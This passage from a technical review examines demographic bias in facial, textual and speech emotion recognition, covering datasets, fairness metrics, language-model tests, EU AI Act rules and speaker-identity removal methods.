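|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 1,257 | 72.3% | 73.7% | 74.2% |
| Female | 1,619 | 74.1% | 74.1% | 74.4% |
| White | 2,225 | 74.7% | 74.9% | 75.6% |
| Black | 204 | 76.3% | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| Asian | 447 | 67.8% | 69.9% | 70.4% |
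| Aged 0–3 | 158 | 80.2% | 71.9% | 65.0% |
| Aged 4–19 | 471 | 61.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% |
| Aged 20–39 | 1,654 | 74.9% | 75.8% | 76.4% |
| Aged 40–69 | 501 | 73.8% | 74.4% | 72.1% |
| Aged 70 or over | 92 | 60.8% | 54.3% | 62.2% |

The baseline's gap between the sexes was less than two points, while the gaps by race and age were much larger. Group size doesn't explain how the racial groups ranked, because Black faces were the rarest and had the highest UAR. This fits Dominguez-Catena and colleagues' finding that unequal group sizes alone do little harm.

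Many of these figures are imprecise. UAR gives every emotion equal weight, and the test set has only five fearful Black faces and two angry children under four. Classifying one of those two children differently therefore changes the under-four group's UAR by seven points, and as few as three photographs could account for the group's 15-point fall under the disentangled model. If each group's recall matched the baseline's overall recall for every emotion, the 95% margin of error from chance alone would be about seven points for Asian faces, ten for Black faces and 13 for people aged 70 or over. The gap between white and Asian faces is probably real.

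Xu and colleagues measure fairness by dividing the lowest group's UAR by the highest group's, so 100% means equality:

| Groups compared | Baseline | Attribute-aware | Disentangled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.6% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Race | 88.8% | 91.6% | 91.9% |
| Age | 75.8% | 71.6% | 81.4% |
| Sex and race combined | 74.8% | 85.3% | 87.7% |

They conclude that the disentangled model is the best at reducing bias. Its largest gain in fairness was for combinations of sex and race, but most of that gain came from worse results for the group that had scored highest. UAR for that group, Black women, fell from 87.6% to 74.6%, while UAR for Asian women, the lowest-scoring group, rose from 65.6% to 69.0%. If the highest score had stayed at 87.6%, the fairness score would have reached only 78.8%. The sample of Black women was small, so the 87.6% may have been a fluke, in which case the drop was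 not a real loss in performance.

The second dataset, CelebA, has nearly 20,000 test images of celebrities, and the models only had to decide whether each person was smiling. The baseline's accuracy, averaged over the smiling and non-smiling classes, was 93.8% for younger women and 89.6% for older men. Xu and colleagues regard all the models as similarly fair on this task. However, the baseline's error rate was about 1.7 times as high for older men (10.4%) as for younger women (6.2%), a difference that is easy to overlook in a fairness score of 95.5%. The disentangled model raised accuracy for older men only to 90.2%.

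### Latent alignment on the same datasets

In *Balancing the Scales*, Rizvi, Seth and Narang (2024) tried to remove the same attributes differently. Their method compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent representation. Adversarial training against a second network, the discriminator, is meant to remove signs of the person's group from those numbers. A third network reconstructs the image from them, so that the compression doesn't discard the expression. A separate classifier then predicts the expression from the latent representation.

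On RAF-DB, Rizvi and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 76.1% over the seven expressions, compared with 74.8% for Xu and colleagues' disentangled model. For people aged 70 or over, the figures were 70.1% and 62.2%. The comparison isn't exact, because Rizvi and colleagues tested on 3,068 images and Xu and colleagues on 2,876. On CelebA, accuracy for older men rose to 92.1%.

The best evidence for the method comes from a test without the discriminator. Average accuracy hardly changed, at 76.0%, but the fairness score fell from 94.2% to 79.2% for race and from 99.9% to 91.4% for sex. The discriminator made the model fairer without visibly reducing accuracy, but five other methods in the paper's comparison scored higher for race, between 96.5% and 97.6%.

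The paper's accuracy of 75.5% for Asian faces is probably wrong, because a fairness score of 94.2% implies 72.6%. The lower figure also fits better with the paper's results for Asian men (73.4%) and Asian women (71.7%). If 72.6% is correct, the improvement over the disentangled model was about two percentage points instead of five.

### Why neutral older faces look sad or angry to a model

RAF-DB has too few older people to show which of their expressions are hard to recognize. *Bridging the gap in FER* (Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues, 2025) examined this question with three networks, MobileNetV3, Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt. The study trained the networks on 257,168 AffectNet images, using a program to estimate each person's age, and tested them on posed photographs of children, adults under 60 and older people.

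Without any correction, ConvNeXt had an average F1 of 0.78 for children, 0.84 for younger adults and 0.75 for older people. The largest drop was for neutral faces, which all three networks often classified as sad or angry when the person was older. They also misclassified sadness as disgust more often in older people than in the other groups. Scores for anger, disgust and happiness differed by less than 0.1 between age groups.

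Gaya-Morey and colleagues produced attention maps, which highlight the pixels where a small change would most affect the network's score for an expression. The maps for neutral, sad and angry faces highlighted much the same areas: the forehead, the eyes and the corners of the mouth. For disgust, the nose and mouth mattered most. Age leaves wrinkles and folds in all these areas, so the team suggests that the networks mistake these marks for signs of emotion.

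This explanation is plausible, but the maps can't confirm it. They show which parts of an image affect a network's output, not how wrinkles change that output, and they differed little between age groups. A better test would be to edit the wrinkles out of the same photographs and check whether the errors disappear.

The test data also limit the comparison. All the older faces came from one collection, FACES, with 114 images per expression, while the younger adults' faces came from five collections. Part of the age gap could come from this difference in sources, although Gaya-Morey and colleagues cite a test of four commercial systems on FACES alone that also found the lowest performance for older people. FACES has no images of surprise, so the networks couldn't mistake an older person's surprise for fear. This inflates their F1 score for fear in older people, and the true age gap may be wider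 than the gap in average scores.

### Three remedies for age bias

Gaya-Morey and colleagues' simplest remedy gives more weight to rare combinations of expression and age group. Each training image has the weight

w = N_min / N

where N is the number of images with the same expression and age group, and N_min is the number in the rarest combination. If the rarest combination has 100 images and another has 10,000, each image in the larger one counts for a hundredth as much.

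The second remedy, multi-task learning, trains the network to estimate the person's age as well as the expression. The third supplies the age as an extra input, so a person or program must provide it whenever the system is used. Both also include the age weighting. The table gives the average F1 for older people.

| Network | No correction | Age weighting | Weighting and age estimation | Weighting and age as input |
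|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 0.733 | 0.762 | 0.780 | 0.786 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.754 | 0.804 | 0.751 | 0.782 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.753 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.798 |

Weighting alone worked best for the two larger networks. Adding age information helped only MobileNetV3, and age estimation cancelled the whole gain from weighting with Swin Transformer. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the weighting.

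With weighting, ConvNeXt's gap between younger adults and older people fell from 0.092 to 0.038. Younger adults didn't lose accuracy, but the score for children fell from 0.781 to 0.770. Most of the gain for older people came from neutral faces. None of the remedies stopped the networks from confusing fear with surprise in children.

Xu and colleagues' disentangled model tries to remove age from the features. Gaya-Morey and colleagues argue against this because they think a model needs information about age to interpret wrinkles correctly. The results so far are inconclusive. In Gaya-Morey and colleagues' study, scores for older people were better when age was supplied as an input, but the gains include the effect of weighting. Xu and colleagues' attribute-aware model did worse than their baseline on people aged 70 or over, but that comparison rests on only 92 faces.

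### Accuracy and fairness across seven models

In a larger comparison, *Faces of Fairness*, Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor (2025) found smaller age gaps. They trained seven models on four combined datasets and measured how much recall differed between groups, averaged over seven expressions. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Average accuracy | Race gap | Sex gap | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
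| POSTER | 62.4% | 14.6 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| ViT | 59.2% | 14.7 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| MobileNet | 57.3% | 12.0 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| CLIP | 47.5% | 14.7 | 7.5 | 4.6 |

POSTER, a network designed to recognize facial expressions, was the most accurate of the seven models but had almost the same race gap as CLIP, the least accurate. CLIP was originally trained on pairs of images and captions, and Hosseini and colleagues retrained only its final part.

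In all seven models, race gaps were the largest and age gaps the smallest. This doesn't necessarily contradict the age study, because an average over seven expressions can hide a failure on one. In five of the models, the largest age gap was for neutral faces (5.6 to 9.5 points). Neutral was also the expression that models most often failed to recognize in older people in Gaya-Morey and colleagues' tests.

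### Multimodal language models

Multimodal language models can label an expression by answering a question about an image, without special training, but their training data may already contain stereotypes. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) examined a very large set of web images and found men over-represented among angry faces and women among happy ones. Chen and Joo found similar differences in how people label the same facial movements. The LAION-5B study used software to classify the faces, so bias in the software may contribute to the pattern.

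Few studies directly test these models by demographic group. One is *From Bias to Balance* (Chhua, Hathalia and colleagues, 2024), a small study that asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to label posed expressions in three collections. The table adds UAR, calculated from the paper's results for each emotion.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, accuracy | 76.2% | 81.1% | 84.5% | 77.1% |
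| GPT-4o, UAR | 64.4% | 75.5% | 78.4% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, accuracy | 77.9% | 80.2% | 83.4% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, UAR | 64.8% | 73.3% | 75.8% | 63.3% |

GPT-4o is about equally accurate on Asian and white faces, but its UAR is almost five points lower for Asian faces. The two measures give different results because the groups have different mixes of expressions. In one of the collections, every Asian and Hispanic face is neutral, and neutral is the easiest expression for both models.

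Chhua and colleagues conclude that all the models they tested made the most errors on Black women. Their results by race don't support this, since both GPT-4o and Gemini did better on Black faces than on white or Asian ones. They could still have done worse on Black women than on Black men, however. Both models also recognised anger more often in Black faces than in white ones, by 10 points for GPT-4o and 17 for Gemini. Amazon's and Microsoft's services showed the same pattern for men. Without knowing how often the models mistook other expressions for anger in each group, we can't tell whether they recognised anger better in Black faces or were just more likely to label Black faces as angry.

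*GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2024) found the opposite order with a different test, in which the model and human participants judged mental states from the eyes. GPT-4o outperformed the participants on upright faces, but it did better on white faces than on others, while the participants showed no significant difference between the two.

A model's labels can also depend on how the prompt is worded. In *Refusal as Silence* (2024), GPT-4V called 13% of women's faces happy when the prompt gave it no persona and 59% when the prompt told it to answer as a white man. A gap measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

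The models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, and larger or more recent evaluations mostly address other questions. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 11,072 faces and compared them by dataset and emotion. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 61.6% of the time. GPT-5 was right 23.2% of the time, largely because it tended to answer "neutral" when an image was blurry. Some of the images came from RAF-DB, which labels faces by sex, race and age, so researchers could score the answers for those images by group with little extra work.

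*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) compared demographic groups and found smaller disparities for images and video than for audio. The visual tasks included identity verification and activity recognition but not expression recognition, so the result may not apply to emotion.

Future comparisons will also need to report how well the models perform overall. Salas-Cáceres and colleagues found that vision-language models strongly favoured happiness and often had an F1 near zero for fear or anger, so a small gap between groups on those emotions would mean little.

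### Microsoft's withdrawal and the EU's ban

Microsoft decided in June 2022 to stop offering emotion detection in its facial recognition software, according to Smith Brain Trust's *Is Race a Factor in Facial Recognition Tech?* (2022), a publication of the business school where Rhue taught. Customers could still turn to other suppliers.

The European Union went further in one respect with its AI Act, adopted in 2024. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The prohibition applies however accurate a system is, so an employer couldn't avoid it by showing that the software works equally well for every group.

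The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes faces and voices. The ban itself doesn't mention biometric data, but the European Commission interpreted it in line with that definition in its guidelines of February 2025. Software that analyses only the words of an employee's emails is therefore outside the ban. The Act doesn't count pain or fatigue as emotions, so a camera that checks whether a lorry driver is tired would be legal even without the safety exception.

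The Act's preamble gives reasons similar to Barrett and colleagues' criticisms. It states that emotional expression varies between cultures, between situations and even within one person, and that the systems have limited reliability and specificity. It also warns of discrimination and the power imbalance between employers and workers.

Elsewhere, emotion recognition is generally still legal in the EU, although the Act classes it as high-risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, a call centre may use voice analysis to track its customers' anger but not its agents'. The ban doesn't cover agents at the British call centres where sentiment scores can affect pay, because those centres are outside the EU.

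## Gaps found in sentiment and emotion recognition from text

The wording of a message can reflect who wrote it, and messages often mention other people. Studies of bias in text therefore test whether a model's prediction changes with the person mentioned, for instance when "my aunt is furious" becomes "my uncle is furious", and whether the model is less accurate for some writers than for others.

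A model that treats the people mentioned in a text equally may not be equally accurate for all writers, and vice versa. For example, if a developer replaced every name and gendered word with "person" before the model processed a message, swapping "aunt" for "uncle" would have no effect, but the model could still misread writers whose dialect was rare in its training data. Strictly, only the difference in accuracy between writers is subject-dependent bias, because the subject is the writer.

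### Sentences that differ only in the person mentioned

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) introduced the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of 8,640 short English sentences based on 11 templates. Seven templates combine a person with an emotion word, as in "Latoya feels angry". The other four have no emotion word, as in "I saw Latoya in the market".

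Each template is filled with 60 different terms for a person. Forty are first names, such as Latoya, Darnell, Heather and Frank, with ten each for African American women, African American men, European American women and European American men. The other 20 form pairs such as "my mom" and "my dad". Seven templates also include an emotion word, chosen from 20 words, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness. The other four have no emotion word, so the total is 7 × 60 × 20 + 4 × 60 = 8,640 sentences.

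The corpus has no correct scores, so it tests whether a system gives the same score to two sentences that differ only in the person's sex or race. Suppose a system that rates sadness from 0 to 1 gives 0.74 to "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" and 0.71 to the same sentence with "my dad", a difference of 0.03. Kiritchenko and Mohammad calculated 1,584 such differences between the sexes for each system. For race, they compared the average score for the 20 African American names with the average for the 20 European American names, which gave 144 differences. They then used a statistical test to check whether scores were consistently higher for one group.

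A 2018 competition on emotion in tweets used the corpus as a hidden second test. Fifty teams entered 219 systems, counting a team's anger and joy models separately. Of these, 167 (76%) gave consistently higher scores to one sex or the other, and 186 (85%) gave consistently higher scores to one racial group or the other. The table shows how many systems scored each group higher.

| Predicted score | Systems | Higher for women | Higher for men | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names |
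|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 21 | 13 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 46 | 12 | 23 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 45 | 25 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 46 | 18 | 16 | 35 | 5 |
| Valence | 36 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 29 |

The pattern is clearer for race than for gender. Most systems associated African American names with more anger, fear and sadness, and European American names with more joy and more positive sentiment.

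Most differences were small. Among systems that consistently scored one group higher, the average difference was 0.03 or less for gender and about 0.01 or less for race. The race figures are smaller partly because averaging over 20 names reduces the effect of any one name. The largest difference for a single pair of sentences was 0.34, enough to change a score from mild to strong emotion.

A system could also pass the test if its score differences went in both directions and cancelled out. On the four emotions, systems with no consistent gender bias changed their scores by 0.04 to 0.05 on average when the person's sex changed, compared with 0.01 to 0.025 for systems with a consistent bias. Most of the systems with no consistent bias also did poorly on real tweets.

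The stereotypes probably didn't come from the competition's training tweets. Kiritchenko and Mohammad trained a simple baseline only on those tweets, and it gave slightly higher anger, fear and sadness scores to European American names, while most systems did the reverse. Many of the other systems also used word lists or models trained on larger text collections, and the stereotypes more likely came from these.

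Templates limit what the corpus can reveal. In *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that templates allow precise control but have less variety than natural language. In a sentence such as "Jasmine feels ecstatic", the emotion word almost determines the answer. A stereotype could have more influence when a message is ironic or ambiguous.

Names are also an imperfect sign of race. Many African Americans are called Stephanie or Andrew, and names such as Latoya and Betsy may suggest age or social class as well. A model may have seen some names far less often than others. Averaging over 20 names doesn't remove such influences if most names on a list share them, so a difference between the lists may not be due to race alone.

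### Gender stereotypes in language models

*Angry Men, Sad Women* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, Mistral-7b and three sizes of Llama 2 for gender stereotypes. It used 7,586 short descriptions of events from an international survey, such as "When I had a serious argument with a dear person". The prompt told the model to take the role of a man or a woman and name the main emotion it would feel in that role. With three wordings of the role, this produced 227,580 answers across the five models.

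| Emotion | Answers in the role of a man | Answers in the role of a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |

Anger made up about 12% of the usable answers for men and 7% of those for women. The largest Llama 2 model had one of the widest gaps, with 3,270 anger answers for men and 645 for women. Mistral-7b had the smallest gaps overall.

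Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues then compared the answers of one model, Llama2-13b, with the emotions that the survey's respondents had reported. In the role of a man, the model identified 93% of the events that had made people angry, but only 51% of its anger answers were correct. In the role of a woman, it identified 49%, and 81% of its anger answers were correct. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives the ratio of anger answers to events that really involved anger, which is 1.8 in the male role and 0.6 in the female role. For sadness, the ratio is 1.0 in the male role and 2.1 in the female role.

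Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the answers reflect stereotypes rather than people's actual experience. The evidence supports this for the events in the survey, but it can't show how often women and men feel angry in daily life, because the survey asked people for examples of particular emotions. Prompting a model to play a woman also encourages it to generalise about women, which is different from asking it to judge one person's emotion.

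In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) made a female and a male version of 1,000 automatically generated photo captions. They then asked six models to choose the likely emotions of the person described from a list of 26. The models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek, Llama 3.3, TinyLlama and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

Herbert and colleagues used a chi-squared test to compare how often each model chose each emotion for women and for men. They report bias in three of the six models: GPT-4o mini for doubt or confusion, Mistral for pleasure, and Llama for anticipation and sensitivity. But these are only four significant results in 155 tests, and about eight would be expected by chance alone. The effects are also tiny, with Cramér's V below 0.04 for all four when calculated from the published figures.

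This is weak evidence of either bias or fairness. The test treats the two versions of a caption as unrelated, although they differ only in gender, so it could miss a small, consistent shift that a paired test like Kiritchenko and Mohammad's would detect.

The team also tried four remedies on Mistral. Three changed only the prompt, by telling the model to disregard gender bias, showing it a woman and a man with identical emotions, or having it explain its reasoning first. The fourth was fine-tuning, or further training, on 100 other captions, each in a female and a male version with the same emotion labels. The table gives the sum of the 26 chi-squared values for each version of the model. A lower sum means more similar predictions for women and men.

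| Version of Mistral | Labels given | Significant emotions | Sum of chi-squared values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,928 | 1 | 23.4 |
| Told to disregard bias | 6,312 | 1 | 19.2 |
| Example pair | 10,310 | 5 | 44.9 |
| Reasoning first | 17,199 | 1 | 22.6 |
| Fine-tuned | 11,450 | 0 | 8.1 |

The drop from one significant emotion to none is weak evidence that fine-tuning worked, because one in 26 is what chance would produce. The sums are better evidence. The fine-tuned model gave nearly twice as many labels as the original, which would have raised the sum if the relative gaps had stayed the same, but the sum fell by about two-thirds. By the same reasoning, the example pair may have done less harm than its five significant emotions suggest. Herbert and colleagues didn't compare any version's answers with the human labels, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning made the model less accurate.

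It is unclear why the two studies found such different effects. Telling a model to play a role may bring out stereotypes that matter less when a caption describes a particular person. However, the studies also used mostly different models, and only one allowed several emotions per answer. Giving both prompts to the same models would help separate these explanations.

### Words that mean different things in different communities

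The Equity Evaluation Corpus keeps the wording fixed, but writers choose their own words, and the same word can express different feelings in different communities. A teenager who calls a concert "sick" is probably praising it. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "You're a fool", which is often playful among African Americans but which white readers may take as an insult. Annotators from outside the community may make the same mistake.

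Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, compared sentences in standard English with versions in African American English. Flair, a sentiment tool based on machine learning, scored "All my friends on the porch and never in the house" at 0.98 on a scale from −1 to 1. The score fell to −0.73 when the sentence used dialect spellings and replaced "friends" with a reclaimed form of a racial slur. Dialect spelling without the slur lowered the score much less, from 1.00 for "I can't forget you" to 0.91 for "Cant fuhgit you".

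VADER and TextBlob, which rely on word lists and rules, scored both versions of the porch sentence as 0. The scores may be equal because neither tool found a word it associates with sentiment, rather than because the tools are fair. TextBlob scored "You're black" as −0.17 and "You're white" as 0. These are selected examples without correct labels, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how often it occurs.

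### False anger in African American English

Dorn and colleagues measured errors on a sample from 2.7 million tweets posted in the Los Angeles area between 2010 and 2014. A program scored each tweet for features of African American English, such as the "be" in "I be out every Friday", which marks a habit. Annotators then labelled the emotions in 875 tweets, about half of which had high dialect scores. Three of the 12 annotators were African Americans who spoke the dialect, and only their labels counted for the high-dialect tweets.

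SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the low-dialect tweets without anger and 60% of the high-dialect ones. GPT-4o mini made this mistake less often overall, but 2.8 times as often on high-dialect tweets as on low-dialect ones. It also missed joy four times as often in high-dialect tweets. Since it missed about 9% of joyful tweets on average, it probably missed around 4% of the low-dialect ones and 14% of the high-dialect ones.

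These gaps did not show in the overall scores. GPT-4o mini's average recall was 70% on all the tweets and 69% on the high-dialect ones, and its precision was slightly higher on the high-dialect tweets. The gaps were only slightly smaller for Latimer, a version of GPT-4o mini further trained on texts such as community oral histories. Its false-anger rate was 2.6 times as high on high-dialect tweets, and it missed joy 3.5 times as often.

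SpanEmo's 60% needs some caution because the study counted an emotion as present if the model gave it a score of just 0.05, which produces many false alarms for everyone. A higher threshold would have lowered both rates, but GPT-4o mini, which had no such threshold, showed a similar relative gap.

The labels are another weakness. One person labelled about a quarter of the high-dialect tweets, and two people labelled the rest. All 12 annotators labelled low-dialect tweets, so the two groups of tweets differ in annotators as well as dialect. The difference in annotators probably doesn't explain the false anger, because the African American annotators generally marked anger more readily than the others, which should have reduced false alarms. It could explain part of the gap in disgust, which they marked less often than the others did in high-dialect tweets.

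Profanity may account for some of the gap. Two of the features in the dialect score involve profanity, and the labels from the models and the other annotators depended more on it than the African American annotators' labels did. Comparing these tweets with equally profane tweets in standard English would show how much of the gap is not due to profanity.

Dorn and colleagues also found that models predicted more anger in neighbourhoods with more African American residents, with a median correlation of 0.27. Some of this may reflect real differences in mood, but a map of public well-being based on such predictions would overstate anger in these neighbourhoods.

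### Women's and men's writing

The evidence on writers' sex comes from much larger samples. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) tested word lists, trained classifiers and nine open language models on 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a platform where people tag their posts with their own mood. A classification counted as an error if it labelled a negative post positive, a positive post negative, or an emotional post neutral.

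Men's posts had higher error rates with every type of model. In the preplanned part of the analysis, confusion between positive and negative was significantly more common for men in 115 of 144 combinations of model and mood, and for women in none. With so many posts, however, the size of the gap matters more than its statistical significance.

Smirnov and colleagues express the size as the false difference that would appear between a group of women and a group of men who felt an emotion equally often:

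false difference = share detected in women / share detected in men − 1

If a model detected 60% of women's excited posts and 50% of men's, excitement would seem 20% more common among women even if it were equally common in both groups. This false difference exceeded 10% in 48% of the combinations of model and mood. It averaged 24% for excitement, 17% for fury and 4% for annoyance. A researcher who tracks emotions on social media could therefore mistake a change in the share of posts written by women for a change in the public mood.

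Human readers have the same difficulty. In a separate set of 1,001 event descriptions, annotators misjudged the emotion in 27.8% of cases when the writer was a man and 23.6% when the writer was a woman. When the five judgements of each description were combined by majority vote, the error rates were 23.4% for men and 18.2% for women, a difference that was barely significant.

Smirnov and colleagues suggest that models may learn this weakness from annotators, but results from hotel reviews indicate that annotators can't be the whole explanation. In *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis*, Thelwall (2018) trained models to predict the star ratings that British TripAdvisor users gave with their reviews, so no outside annotator was involved. For three-star hotels, predictions from a model trained on 4,000 reviews correlated with the ratings at about 0.78 for women and 0.76 for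 men. The gap persisted when the model was trained only on men's reviews.

A companion paper, Thelwall's *Gender bias in sentiment analysis* (2018), tested a word-list method and concluded that men's sentiment is harder to detect because it is less explicit. That would also explain why human readers have difficulty detecting it. Men on TalkLife may also choose their mood tags less carefully, in which case some of the apparent errors would be labeling mistakes.

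Separate models for women and men don't seem to be the solution. Training on one sex often helped slightly when the amount of data was the same, but Thelwall found that doubling the data by including both sexes always helped more.

### Age and first language

None of these accuracy studies compares writers by age or by whether English is their first language. Both could matter, because slang changes between generations and someone writing in a second language may choose a word that sounds harsher or milder than they intended. Thelwall used only reviews by UK residents, because language and expectations differ between countries. The TalkLife analysis covered only English posts and compared writers only by sex.

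A test for these groups could follow the TalkLife design, with writers who label their own emotions and also report their age and first language. Self-labelling matters especially for second-language writers, because a native speaker labelling their text might misunderstand its tone, and the wrong label would then count as correct.

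## Removing speaker identity from what the model learns

A model that ties its predictions to the speakers in its training data may do better on new people if it can no longer tell those speakers apart. Researchers have tried to do this with noise, adversarial training and causal adjustment. Most of their papers report higher accuracy on new speakers, but few check whether the identity information is gone.

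### Adding noise to features that identity predicts

Wang and colleagues developed Select-Additive Learning in 2016, after finding that sentiment in MOSI depends on the speaker. The method starts with a network already trained to predict sentiment. Let g(X) be the hidden features the network computes from a clip X, and f the classifier that turns them into a prediction.

In the selection phase, a small extra network h learns to predict the hidden features from the speaker's identity Z alone:

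minimise ½(g(X) − h(Z))² + λ‖δ‖₁

Here δ stands for the weights of h. The second term pushes them toward zero, so that h responds only to features that identity predicts well. In the addition phase, the classifier trains again with noise on those features:

minimise ½(y − f(g(X) + h(Z) ∘ ε))²

where y is the label, ε is random noise and ∘ means multiplying item by item. The noise is strongest where h(Z) is largest, so f learns to rely on other features.

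Z only marks which speaker is talking, so the best h(Z) is roughly the speaker's average value for each hidden feature, shrunk toward zero. If a feature averages 2 for one speaker and 0.1 for another, it gets 20 times as much noise for the first speaker. But a feature that averages 2 for everyone also gets strong noise, although its average reveals nothing about identity. In MOSI, each video is a single review, so someone who hated the film will have high averages on features that detect real negative sentiment, and the noise will also hide information the model needs.

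Wang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 62 MOSI speakers and tested it on the remaining 31, as well as on two other datasets, YouTube (47 people) and MOUD (55 Spanish speakers, with their words translated into English). The table shows accuracy before and after Select-Additive Learning.

| Input | MOSI | YouTube | MOUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 67.8% → 73.2% | 60.5% → 65.7% | 52.2% → 56.9% |
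| Voice | 58.8% → 61.8% | 44.1% → 56.4% | 45.5% → 54.9% |
| Face | 57.2% → 63.6% | 49.2% → 54.9% | 55.5% → 54.8% |
| Words and voice | 68.7% → 72.5% | 64.2% → 65.2% | 51.5% → 57.4% |
| Words and face | 70.6% → 73.0% | 64.2% → 66.7% | 54.2% → 57.4% |
| Voice and face | 66.1% → 62.1% | 45.2% → 55.9% | 53.3% → 55.4% |
| All three | 71.5% → 73.0% | 61.1% → 66.7% | 53.1% → 57.4% |

Accuracy rose in 19 of the 21 comparisons. It fell by four points with voice and face on MOSI, and by less than a point with the face alone on MOUD. The overall improvement was statistically significant on each dataset, but with all three inputs on MOSI, the model classified only eight more of the 546 clips correctly. In several of the largest gains, accuracy rose from below 50% to only slightly above it.

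The experiments compare the method only with the original network. Noise often helps a network trained on little data, whichever features it affects. A comparison with the same amount of noise on randomly chosen features would show whether targeting identity matters.

Wang and colleagues also measured how clearly the clips clustered in the network's features, by dividing the distance between clusters by the distance within them. When they grouped clips by sentiment, this ratio rose by 44% for words, 15% for voice and 72% for the face. When they grouped clips by speaker, it also rose, by 9%, 3% and 13%. The speaker clusters didn't weaken, so better detection of sentiment explains the gains more plausibly than removal of identity. This also fits the formulas, in which the addition phase retrains only f, not g, which computes the hidden features.

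### Training against a speaker classifier

Adversarial training does change the features. An encoder turns the clip into features, and two classifiers use them, one to predict the emotion and the other to identify the speaker. The speaker classifier tries to make its own loss small, while the encoder and emotion classifier minimise

emotion loss − λ × speaker loss

The minus sign rewards the encoder for features that make the speaker hard to identify, and λ sets how much this counts.

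*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the gradient reversal layer, a simple way to train all three parts together. The layer sits between the encoder and the speaker classifier. It passes features forward unchanged, but during training it multiplies the correction going back to the encoder by −λ. If a higher value of some feature would help identify the speaker, the speaker classifier learns to use that feature more, while the encoder learns to lower it.

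Tu, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards adversarial learning of speaker-invariant representation for speech emotion recognition*, applied adversarial training to two datasets. Accuracy rose from 53.9% to 56.5% on IEMOCAP speakers not seen in training, and from 81.7% to 83.5% on a Mandarin dataset with 250 speakers, 25 of them in the test set. These are averages over five and three training runs, respectively, with standard deviations of about one point. The evidence that speaker identity had been removed was much weaker, since it was a plot of four speakers' features.

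### Why a failing speaker classifier proves little

Speaker identity can remain in what the model learns even when the speaker classifier does no better than guessing. Li, Tu and colleagues (2019) give one reason in *Speaker-invariant Affective Representation Learning via Adversarial Training*. The encoder can cause the classifier to misidentify a speaker by making that speaker look like another who sounds similar.

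Suppose there are eight training speakers and the speaker loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct speaker. If it gives each speaker a probability of 1/8, the loss is 2.08. If it gives 90% to one wrong speaker and divides the rest equally among the other seven, the loss is 4.25. Gradient reversal therefore rewards a confident mistake more than uncertainty. But if the encoder always makes speaker A look like speaker B and B look like A, a newly trained classifier could learn the swap and identify both.

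Li and colleagues instead train the encoder to maximise the entropy of the speaker classifier's output:

entropy = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

The entropy is 2.08 when all eight speakers are equally likely, but only 0.52 for the confident mistake. On new IEMOCAP speakers, unweighted average recall (UAR) was 57.5% without adversarial training, 58.5% with gradient reversal and 59.9% with the entropy method.

They then tested the same models on MOSEI, where average accuracy was 31.4%, 32.3% and 33.2%. The models ranked in the same order, but none was useful, because always answering "happy" would have been correct more than half the time. A prediction counted as correct if annotators had detected any amount of the predicted emotion, and they had detected happiness in more than 12,000 of the 22,323 clips.

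Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether demographic information survives adversarial training. They trained encoders on tweets to predict either the sentiment of a missing emoji or whether the tweet mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to detect the writer's race, gender or age. The race labels were inferred from dialect and location. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its features to detect the same attributes. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

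| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversarial training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

The adversary's accuracy was around 50% in every case, but the attacker did better with the same design and data, probably because the adversary trains against an encoder that keeps changing, while the attacker trains on a fixed one. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy at detecting race was 59.7%, up from 56.0%.

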